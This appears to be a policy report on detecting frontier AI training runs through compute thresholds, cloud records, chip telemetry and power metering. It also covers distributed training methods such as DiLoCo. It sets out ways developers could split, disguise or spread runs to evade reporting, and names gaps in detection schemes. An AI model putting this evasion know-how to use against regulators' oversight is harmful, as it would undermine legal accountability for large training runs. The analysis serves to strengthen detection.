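# How changes in AI training and inference could defeat compute-based detection, and how governments might adapt

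## What compute-based detection is

Compute-based detection means trying to find AI development that matters to a regulator by observing the hardware and computation it uses. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI model, counted in operations. Training one of the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which leaves traces such as chip orders, rental bills, electricity demand and new buildings. Since 2023, governments have also set legal thresholds for training compute, above which a developer must publish reports or assess risks. As of December 2026, governments have several such thresholds but very little ability to detect who has crossed them.

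### The life of a model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, they run a broad body of data through the model in tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on narrower sets of examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm reinforces the behavior that earned good scores. After deployment, every use of the model is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.

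These stages take different amounts of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, which was broadly true of the models lawmakers had in mind when they set the first thresholds. A single inference request takes little compute, but the requests to a widely used model can add up to several orders of magnitude more compute than its training took. Inference can run on many copies of the model in many places, while training happens over a limited time in a closed system, usually a supercomputer, so officials looking for training expect to find a large amount of compute in one place.

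### How to estimate training compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The same article likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

For pre-training, engineers use a simple approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

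C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (Some models activate only a part of their parameters for any one token; for those, N is the active part.)

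That result is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that three American states have chosen. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

An outsider usually does not have the two numbers the formula needs, and has to start from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and the time they ran. Suppose a developer uses 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and gets 40 per cent of the peak out of them. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 65 days. An observer who knows the chips and the dates but guesses 30 per cent instead of 40 gets a total that is a quarter too low. With thresholds a factor of ten apart, that error is often tolerable, but a mistake about whether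 the chips were training anything at all is much worse.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard for what to count in a model's total training compute, since most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the laws now in force also count later training.

### Why regulators chose compute

Officials would prefer to measure how dangerous a model is, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because using thousands of chips for two months requires a budget. Lawmakers have used this advantage. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* likewise covers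 anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a model above its compute threshold.

The second attraction is that large amounts of compute require scarce chips, big sites and a lot of money, so a high threshold does not affect academics and small companies. These requirements also reduce the number of places to look. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that data centres cost so much upfront that AI developers often rent, which puts a small group of compute providers between the developers and their chips.

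Compute-based detection relies on a real but loose link between a model's training compute and its abilities. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, a relationship described by fitted curves called scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows gradually. On either view, officials cannot tell from compute alone which abilities a model has, but they can use compute to rank models. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and while developers were using that growth to improve abilities, a list of the largest runs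 was a reasonable list of the models worth examining.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a threshold only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it, partly because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. More models also cross any fixed threshold as training compute grows. A legal analysis on Mondaq from the summer of 2026 counts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

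### Thresholds that developers apply to themselves

"Compute oversight" can mean three things, which people often confuse: legal thresholds that rely on developers' own declarations, monitoring by the cloud companies that rent out chips, and outside observation of chips, power and buildings. Only the first is well established in law.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first threshold, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Four laws now have a threshold. California's was the first of the state laws to take effect, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York passed a differently worded act in December 2025, then rewrote it to match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance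 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) traces the change to Governor Hochul's complaint that the first version was not specific enough. Illinois followed in July 2026. The entries for the three states draw mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Threshold (training compute) | Date of effect | What crossing it triggers |
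|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026 | Notice to the Commission; model evaluation and adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Transparency report; safety incident reports within 15 days. With revenue above $500 million: a published safety framework and regular summaries of risk assessments |
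| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: a safety framework and registration, renewed every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: yearly registration, a safety framework and an annual independent audit |

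The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The three states apply their threshold without this flexibility, but they reserve their heavier duties for companies that have both a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million. A company with a model that large but less revenue must file a transparency report and incident reports, and has few other duties.

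All four laws rely on developers to know their own compute totals and act on them. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that self-reporting may become unreliable as companies' incentives to obscure their results grow. The Illinois audit is the strictest check in the table, but it offers limited help here because it checks whether a large developer has kept its promises once the law covers it. A developer that miscounts or stays silent is not audited.

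Congress has not set a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that uses the same 10^26 threshold, was still under revision at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration's order on frontier models creates a voluntary scheme and gives no compute figure. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered.

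### Monitoring by cloud providers

A cloud company could in principle provide the outside check that the declared threshold lacks. Heim and colleagues argue that providers already hold much of the necessary information. They know whom they bill and for how many chips, and they collect basic technical data on how the hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use this information to work out what type of workload (a computing job, or group of jobs, run by one customer or developer) is running and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's code. The provider still couldn't see what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Under their proposal, providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. The most advanced work happens at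 or with the largest cloud companies, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, so some of these companies would be monitoring themselves or a close partner.

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to run know-your-customer programmes, verifying the identity of foreign customers and reporting when those customers train highly capable models. Commerce published a draft rule for cloud providers in January 2024 and another, on reporting by developers themselves, that September. Neither was final when Trump revoked the order, and no general duty on American providers to identify their customers or report large training runs appears to have come into force since.

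A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers chips under American export control that sit in data centres anywhere in the world and serve companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The supplier of such chips needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give those companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed weighted by numerical precision. Facilities networked to share work count together towards this limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*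 (2026), suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns or controls its customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not answer the supplier's questions, the supplier must resolve that red flag before going ahead.

American law now includes know-your-customer checks on rented compute, but only to keep capacity from certain foreign companies. The limit applies to computing speed, not to the total compute used to train a model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's conversion of this limit to about 750 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 of those chips would need roughly a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers far too small to cross a state threshold, but does not cover customers from countries such as Canada,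 whatever their size.

It also exempts from the licence requirement commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. This exception is harder to apply than it looks, because somebody has to know what the chips are doing.

The rule may change, since the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule's legal basis could be disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had backed the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

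### Observation from outside

The remaining approach requires nothing from the developer or its cloud provider. An observer counts chips through sales and customs records, estimates a site's electricity use, or monitors construction. This is plausible because the quantities are large. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the 16,000 chips in the example above draw some 22 megawatts, which a grid operator will notice. The observer learns how much computing capacity exists but not how it is used, since the same 22 megawatts could go into training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

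No law in the table relies on evidence of this kind, and most schemes to collect it are still proposals. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a means of verifying their location. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the act was one of several bills lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The roundup also reported that Nvidia had said it would make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, though Nvidia can drop this policy. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

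### The steps a detector must complete

Suppose an official had all of this, with cloud records, chip counts and power readings to hand, and wanted to find the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run before its developer declared it. Five things would have to go right, in this order:

1. Classify the workloads, that is, judge from outside measurements which of them are training and which are inference or something else.
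2. Link the jobs that belong to the same model, even if they ran at different sites, in different months or under different accounts.
3. Count the compute in the linked jobs, which means settling what belongs in the total as well as doing the multiplication.
4. Compare the total with a threshold that still separates the models worth examining from the rest.
5. Act on the result, by questioning the developer, inspecting the site or telling a provider to withhold chips.

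A mistake at one step makes the later steps unreliable, even if they are done carefully. For example, if four providers each host a quarter of the run and nobody links the pieces, each provider correctly calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its share, which is below the European threshold.

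## Classifying workloads and adding them up

To detect the training run split across four providers, an official needs one rule for deciding which jobs could be training and another for adding those jobs together. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) presents both rules as step-by-step algorithms, which makes its scheme the most fully specified of this kind. The scheme is designed to detect compute structuring, which means splitting or altering workloads so that a reporting rule does not apply to them.

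They compare it with transaction structuring in finance. Banks must report large transactions, so people who launder money or evade tax sometimes split a large payment into smaller ones below the reporting limit. A developer could split a training run the same way. The pieces might run one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced, or side by side under several accounts while exchanging updates. Seferis and Fist also include disguise, such as making training look like a weather simulation. Unlike a bank, which knows when it is handling a payment, a cloud provider must first work out what kind of job a customer is running.

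### What a provider can measure

Heim and colleagues drew on conversations with cloud providers and on the privacy policies of large and small providers, such as Amazon and Lambda, to establish what providers already record and how easily a customer could distort those records.

| Information | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
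| Billing records | Type and number of chips reserved, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some did | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

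The billing record is probably the most useful item in the table. It gives a provider everything needed for the hardware-based estimate except the share of peak speed the chips reached, so on its own it gives an upper limit on the compute used. Measurements of how busy the chips were supply that missing share. Seferis and Fist would also use the internet traffic into and out of the data centre. A normal training run exchanges no data with the outside world, so a job that resembles training but sends large amounts of data elsewhere deserves further investigation.

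### Labelling each job

In the first algorithm, the provider labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training. For any other job, the provider compares three measures with their cut-offs: the total number of operations, the average speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers, which is the rate at which they can pass data to each other. A job that reaches all three cut-offs gets the label "training", a job that reaches one or two gets "potentially training", and a job that reaches none gets "non-training".

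Large-scale pre-training scores high on all three. Thousands of chips work on different parts of the data or the model, and they must combine their results after every step before continuing. This takes a lot of computation and very fast connections, and developers want it finished within months. Rendering a film may also take many operations, but one frame hardly depends on the next, so the servers can work with slower links.

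Seferis and Fist would rather wrongly flag a job than miss a training run. They argue that disguising a training job should fail because adding fake activity can only raise the totals. The training itself still needs the same computation, speed and bandwidth, so the provider doesn't have to recognise the disguise as long as the cut-offs lie below what serious training requires.

That argument seems right, but it would lead to unnecessary inspections, because the size of a job is weak evidence of its purpose. A large climate simulation can reach all three cut-offs, and so can the chips that run a popular chatbot. The algorithm would label both "training", whatever the customer had declared. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. Whether the number of inspections stays small depends on where the official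 sets the cut-offs.

### Adding the jobs together

The second algorithm handles one customer at a time. The provider collects all of the customer's jobs that could be training and goes through every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, since they might be stages of a single run. It counts jobs that ran at the same time together only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, since the parts of one training run have to share updates. A final pass combines both types to cover runs that someone split both over time and across accounts.

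The provider then compares the total with the legal threshold, and the total divided by the duration with the speed cut-off. The customer goes on a list for inspection if either figure reaches its limit, so a customer can be listed for speed even when the total is still far below the threshold.

The official would rely mainly on this speed test. Suppose the law sets a threshold of C operations and the official wants to catch anyone who would reach it within T seconds. Anyone who does so must average at least C/T operations per second, however they divide the work. Splitting a run into twenty consecutive jobs makes each job smaller but doesn't change the average speed. The official can also act early, because the speed is visible in the first days of a run, while the total is visible only at the end.

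The cut-off for exchanged data needs its own estimate. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of times training updates it, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, stored at two bytes per parameter, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes. If the developer updates the model after every 16 million tokens, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 940,000 updates, and the parts of the run exchange roughly 750 petabytes in all. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a cut-off of 750 terabytes. This is a lot of data for two unrelated customers to exchange, but backups and ordinary file transfers between a company's own sites could also reach it.

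Seferis and Fist say little about how a flagged job would be inspected. This is a gap because the provider's records aren't enough to determine what the job was for. An inspector would have to ask the customer for records and then decide whether to believe them.

### Setting the cut-offs for a 10^26 rule

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist propose a cut-off of 10^24 for any single job, a hundredth of the legal figure, so that the pieces of a split run still attract attention. They give no number for the speed cut-off. They do say that it should be low enough that nobody can train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. The official can work out the rest from the speed of a chip:

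| Time taken to reach 10^26 FLOP | Average speed needed | H100 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, a typical run according to Seferis and Fist | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | About 29,000 |
| 18 months, the longest they expect a developer to accept | 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s | About 5,300 |
| 3 years, the proposed cut-off | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s | About 2,700 |

The cut-off in the last row is less than a tenth of the speed of a typical run, so a developer who wanted to stay below it would have to slow down a great deal. It also solves the problem of the four providers. Each of them hosts 4,000 chips, which run at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and perform 9 × 10^24 operations. Both figures are above the cut-offs, so each provider would put the customer on the inspection list even if it never heard from the other three. (Under a 10^26 rule this inspection would end with an apology, since even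 the whole run is below the threshold.)

The number of chips needed to reach the cut-off depends on how a provider interprets a job's "theoretical" operations, which the algorithm uses. If the provider takes this to mean the chips' peak speed instead of the speed they reach in practice, about 1,100 H100 chips are enough. The European threshold is ten times lower, so the same reasoning gives a speed cut-off of about 10^17 FLOP/s, or 270 chips (34 servers with eight chips each) running at 40 per cent of their peak. Many universities and medium-sized companies would reach this cut-off, so an official applying the scheme to the European threshold would have to inspect far more customers than Seferis and Fist had in mind.

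The bandwidth cut-off adds to the number of jobs flagged as potentially training. Seferis and Fist set it at the rate of the best connections between chips, and a job is flagged if it reaches any one cut-off. A provider that records the bandwidth available to a customer, rather than the bandwidth the customer uses, would flag almost every job on a modern AI cluster.

### Jobs that never enter the sum

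The scheme can also miss a large amount of computation if it is split into small jobs. The second algorithm adds up only the jobs that the first one has flagged, so it never counts a job that falls below every cut-off. Slightly more than a hundred jobs of just under 10^24 operations each add up to 10^26 operations. If they are all slow and loosely connected enough to count as "non-training", the official's total for that customer is zero.

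This loophole matters mainly for jobs that run at the same time. Their combined speed could be far above the cut-off, and they might exchange plenty of data, but the provider checks for this only among jobs it has already flagged. Jobs that run one after another are of little concern, because at a speed below the cut-off they need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

A provider could fix this by adding up a customer's jobs before classifying them. It would total all the chip-hours it bills to the customer, apply the speed test to that total, and then check which jobs might be training. This relies on billing records, which customers find hardest to distort, and it catches a customer who rents 30,000 chips in a hundred portions. However, it also flags every film studio and search company that rents chips on a large scale. Lowering the cut-off for single jobs would help less, because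 customers could split their work into even smaller jobs.

### Whether the assumptions hold in 2026

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their scheme works only if fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model. Those providers must be able to measure each job, know who their customers are, and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator. The scheme also depends on the developer being in a hurry.

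The number of providers looks about right for complete runs, but to catch compute structuring, which splits runs into pieces, the official would need reports from many more companies. Training a frontier model cost around $100 million by the estimate Seferis and Fist use, and they expect the figure to rise, which keeps small firms out. Heim and colleagues named nine of the most notable large cloud companies in 2024, and Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) still describes partnerships with cloud providers as the way frontier companies get the best chips. However, a piece of a run at the speed cut-off needs 2,700 chips and about 4 megawatts, which a provider far too small to train a frontier model can supply.

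The assumption that providers know their customers is weaker. Seferis and Fist note that providers already hold names, addresses and card details, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Cloud compute is also "more than sufficient" for training a frontier model, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommended identity checks in the United States in October 2023, three years before the narrow export rule took effect.

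Checking a customer's name is also easier than finding out who is behind it. The second algorithm starts from a single customer number, so a developer that rents through three subsidiaries appears as three customers, each with its own total. Banks handle a similar problem with "enhanced due diligence" on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns them. Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers could do the same for the few customers who rent at this scale. The checks would be slow and expensive, but these customers' bills run to tens of millions of dollars.

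Shared reports barely exist. Seferis and Fist concede that this part of their proposal is "only partially implemented" and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest exchanging customer numbers instead of legal names to protect privacy. That works only if all providers give the same company the same number, which again requires somebody to work out who owns what. American law could be another obstacle, because a provider that monitors customers purely because the government wants it to may count as an agent of the government, and the constitutional limits on searches could then apply. Usage figures such as chip-hours probably have less legal protection than the encrypted contents of a job, which is another reason to rely on the billing record.

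The most convincing of the five assumptions is that the developer is in a hurry. A company that competes with others can't spend three years on one model. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a run that takes three years will be 64 times smaller than the largest runs by the time it finishes. Seferis and Fist call such a delay "effectively safe". This is too generous if the worry is about a fixed ability, such as helping someone to build a weapon, because the slow model would still have that ability when it was finished. The delay would, however, give governments valuable time to prepare.

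### Telling training from inference on real chips

The remaining assumption is that providers can measure each job well enough, which researchers can test in a laboratory. Seferis and Fist ran no experiments, and they note that the workload records some cloud companies have published do not represent frontier training. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have public computing centres publish measurements of known training, inference and non-AI jobs so that researchers could compare their methods on the same data.

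Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a small collection of this sort. They used nine models of Nvidia graphics processors, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Once a second they read nine counters built into the chips, which cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, data traffic and how busy the chip is. Reading the counters doesn't slow the job down or give access to its code or data. The collection holds 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

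They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on the answer, to judge half a minute of readings at a time. It was right in 98.2 per cent of cases across the collection. For users who hid nothing, it made no mistakes on new runs from chip models in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. However, a classifier trained on a single consumer chip often got more than half of its answers wrong on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from a broad range of hardware.

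The method works because training uses roughly three times the energy of inference on the same text, since inference skips four of the six operations in the pre-training formula. How the readings change over time also matters. Rahman and Tajdari tested a simpler measure, the ratio of computation to memory traffic, and found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. This counts against any scheme that relies on a few fixed quantities, including the first algorithm of Seferis and Fist, and supports recording how a job behaves over time.

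The classifier became less reliable under deliberate deception. In the hardest cases, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguised training of a type it had not seen before.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence against compute structuring fails if customers can fool the provider's classifier. Seferis and Fist could answer that their cut-offs work whatever the job looks like. Both points are reasonable, and the two methods work better together. The cut-offs produce a list of large jobs that includes a lot of inference, so someone still has to pick out the training jobs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training cases. At that rate, a provider that classified 100,000 ordinary jobs would get about 3,000 false alarms, but it would get only about 30 if it first used the cut-offs to narrow the list to 1,000 large jobs.

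The experiments were far from the conditions of a real data centre. They all used single servers with at most eight chips, while the run in the earlier example uses 16,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to be easier to recognise because of the traffic between servers, which is plausible but untested. They assumed that the counters' readings could be trusted, and they didn't test chips from other makers, such as Google's, or inference for many simultaneous users, which is the most common large workload that a provider would have to tell apart from training.

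### Developers that own their data centres

This last assumption is reasonable for rented chips. The customer controls the software that runs on the chips, but the provider owns the machines and reads the counters. A developer with its own data centre controls everything, including what the official sees. There is no bill from an independent provider and no customer to identify, and nobody outside the company has a reason to keep records. The assumption fits the industry worse than the scheme's other conditions do, because some leading developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, and others have close ties to the company that supplies their chips.

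Heim and colleagues define a compute provider broadly enough to include a company that supplies only itself, so that a developer can't escape a rule by calling its use internal. But such a company would be reporting on itself, so officials would again be relying on self-declaration, though in more detail. Rahman and Tajdari think their method could still work if the chips protected the counters against tampering, which would require new security features in the hardware.

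Another answer is to take measurements at the edge of the site, with equipment that the developer does not control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether a power meter on the supply cable would be enough to detect training. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate at once and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less. This cycle repeats about once a second and appears as a regular ripple in the site's power use. Inference for many users has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

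The frequency of the beat drifts, though, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating processor or a congested cable slows the whole run for anything from seconds to hours, so a test that looks for a ripple at one fixed frequency soon loses it. To follow the drifting signal, Kimpson and colleagues used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that works out the signal's most likely path. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter only has to take two readings a second, which modest equipment can do.

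Hiding from such a meter seems to be hard and to take a lot of extra compute. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight techniques an operator might use, and over a full day their method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective one. In small-scale training, that technique also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. This is almost as useful to an official as detection, since a developer that needs two or three times as many chips has more to explain.

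All of these results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and they had to invent their own model of the power draw of inference. They also point out that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle sets it off. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent site would trigger about three alarms over the 288 periods in a day, unless the official waited for several in a row. Even a correct alarm does not give the official a compute total for the model.

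### Failures that Seferis and Fist expect

Seferis and Fist list three developments that could defeat their scheme. Better training methods worry them least. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and say officials can respond by lowering the cut-offs without changing the scheme's algorithms. The algorithms could indeed stay the same, but lower cut-offs catch more customers. After two years of such progress, the speed cut-off for an equally able model would fall to about 300 H100 chips, close to today's figure for the European threshold.

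Seferis and Fist also mention models whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have shown that removing the safety training from such a model is easy and cheap, and the job uses too little compute for any threshold to catch. Seferis and Fist considered this mostly a future problem because they assumed dangerous abilities would appear at roughly a hundred times the compute of the models they were writing about.

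The paper treats the cut-off for exchanged data as the most serious point of failure. The second algorithm joins parallel jobs only when they exchange large amounts of data. If developers learn to train a frontier model in parts that exchange almost no data, the provider will have no measured link between the parts and no reason to add them up. Detection becomes harder still if the parts can also be small, because a hundred jobs, each a hundredth of the total size, are much harder to notice than ten jobs that are each a tenth.

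## Linking jobs when a run is spread over many sites

Until recently, an official who suspected that several sites were training one model could have checked the traffic between them. The parts of a run had to exchange so much data that a developer could not spread them over distant sites without special cables. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut this traffic several hundredfold, and by March 2026 one group had trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on servers linked by ordinary internet connections. Such runs are still well below the legal thresholds, but the methods make it harder to recognise that separate jobs are parts of one run.

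### Why ordinary training needs one cluster

Developers usually spread training over many chips using data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the predictions. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, so that all the copies are identical when the next batch starts. A large run repeats this training step hundreds of thousands of times.

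A gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model. With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of about 112 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to send that much data every step. Home connections are far slower. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts a typical upload speed at 0.06 Gbit/s and calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years.

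Every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, and a broken chip holds up the whole run. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers therefore put several thousand chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables. Although regulators never asked for this arrangement, it gave them large, conspicuous sites to look for.

### Training alone for hundreds of steps

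DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets sites exchange their changes far less often. Douillard and colleagues, who developed it at Google DeepMind, divide the training into rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. At the end, site i has the parameters θᵢ.
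3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved, θ − θᵢ, and shares the result.
4. The sites average these differences, Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ), where k is the number of sites, and use Δ to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

If the update were simply θ − Δ, the new model would be the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Inside each site, training still uses fast connections and an exchange at every step.

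With H = 500, the sites in the example exchange 140 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds instead of every 10. Average traffic before any compression falls from 112 to about 0.2 Gbit/s, which an ordinary business connection can handle.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse. In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues had eight sites train a model with 150 million parameters and share changes every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Conventional training with the same compute and data reached 15.30, so the rare exchanges did no harm here. Perplexity did rise with longer gaps, and was 2.9 per cent higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

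Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested larger models, with an exchange every 30 steps. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher than in conventional training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo was slightly better than conventional training at 2.4 billion parameters, and runs with 4 and 10 billion confirmed the trend. The penalty therefore shrinks as models grow, but it increases with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much. Extrapolating that far from eight sites is very uncertain,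 but the trend helps detection, because a developer who spreads a run over more sites needs more chips.

In the original DiLoCo, all sites wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush and colleagues at Google removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program called the syncer collects a piece of the model from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. It then sends back the updated piece while the sites carry on training. Models trained this way, with up to 9 billion parameters, did about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year. With the chips split into eight separate groups, they were doing useful work for 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in a conventional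 run. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter article on the same work, reports a more practical test. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing lines between data centres can supply. By the arithmetic above, the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter run would need only about 2 Gbit/s if its sites exchanged changes every 500 steps. The published tests are much smaller, so the quality of a model that large trained this way is an open question.

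The new method's flexibility matters to officials as much as its low traffic. Sites can join or leave during the run and can use chips of different generations. In one experiment, the Google team let the number of groups rise from four to 16 for part of the run, which shortened training by 38 per cent. Jobs in the same run therefore no longer have to start or stop together, or use the same kind of chip. However, every site communicates with the same syncer, so an inspector who finds the syncer can identify all the sites.

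### Companies that join their own data centres

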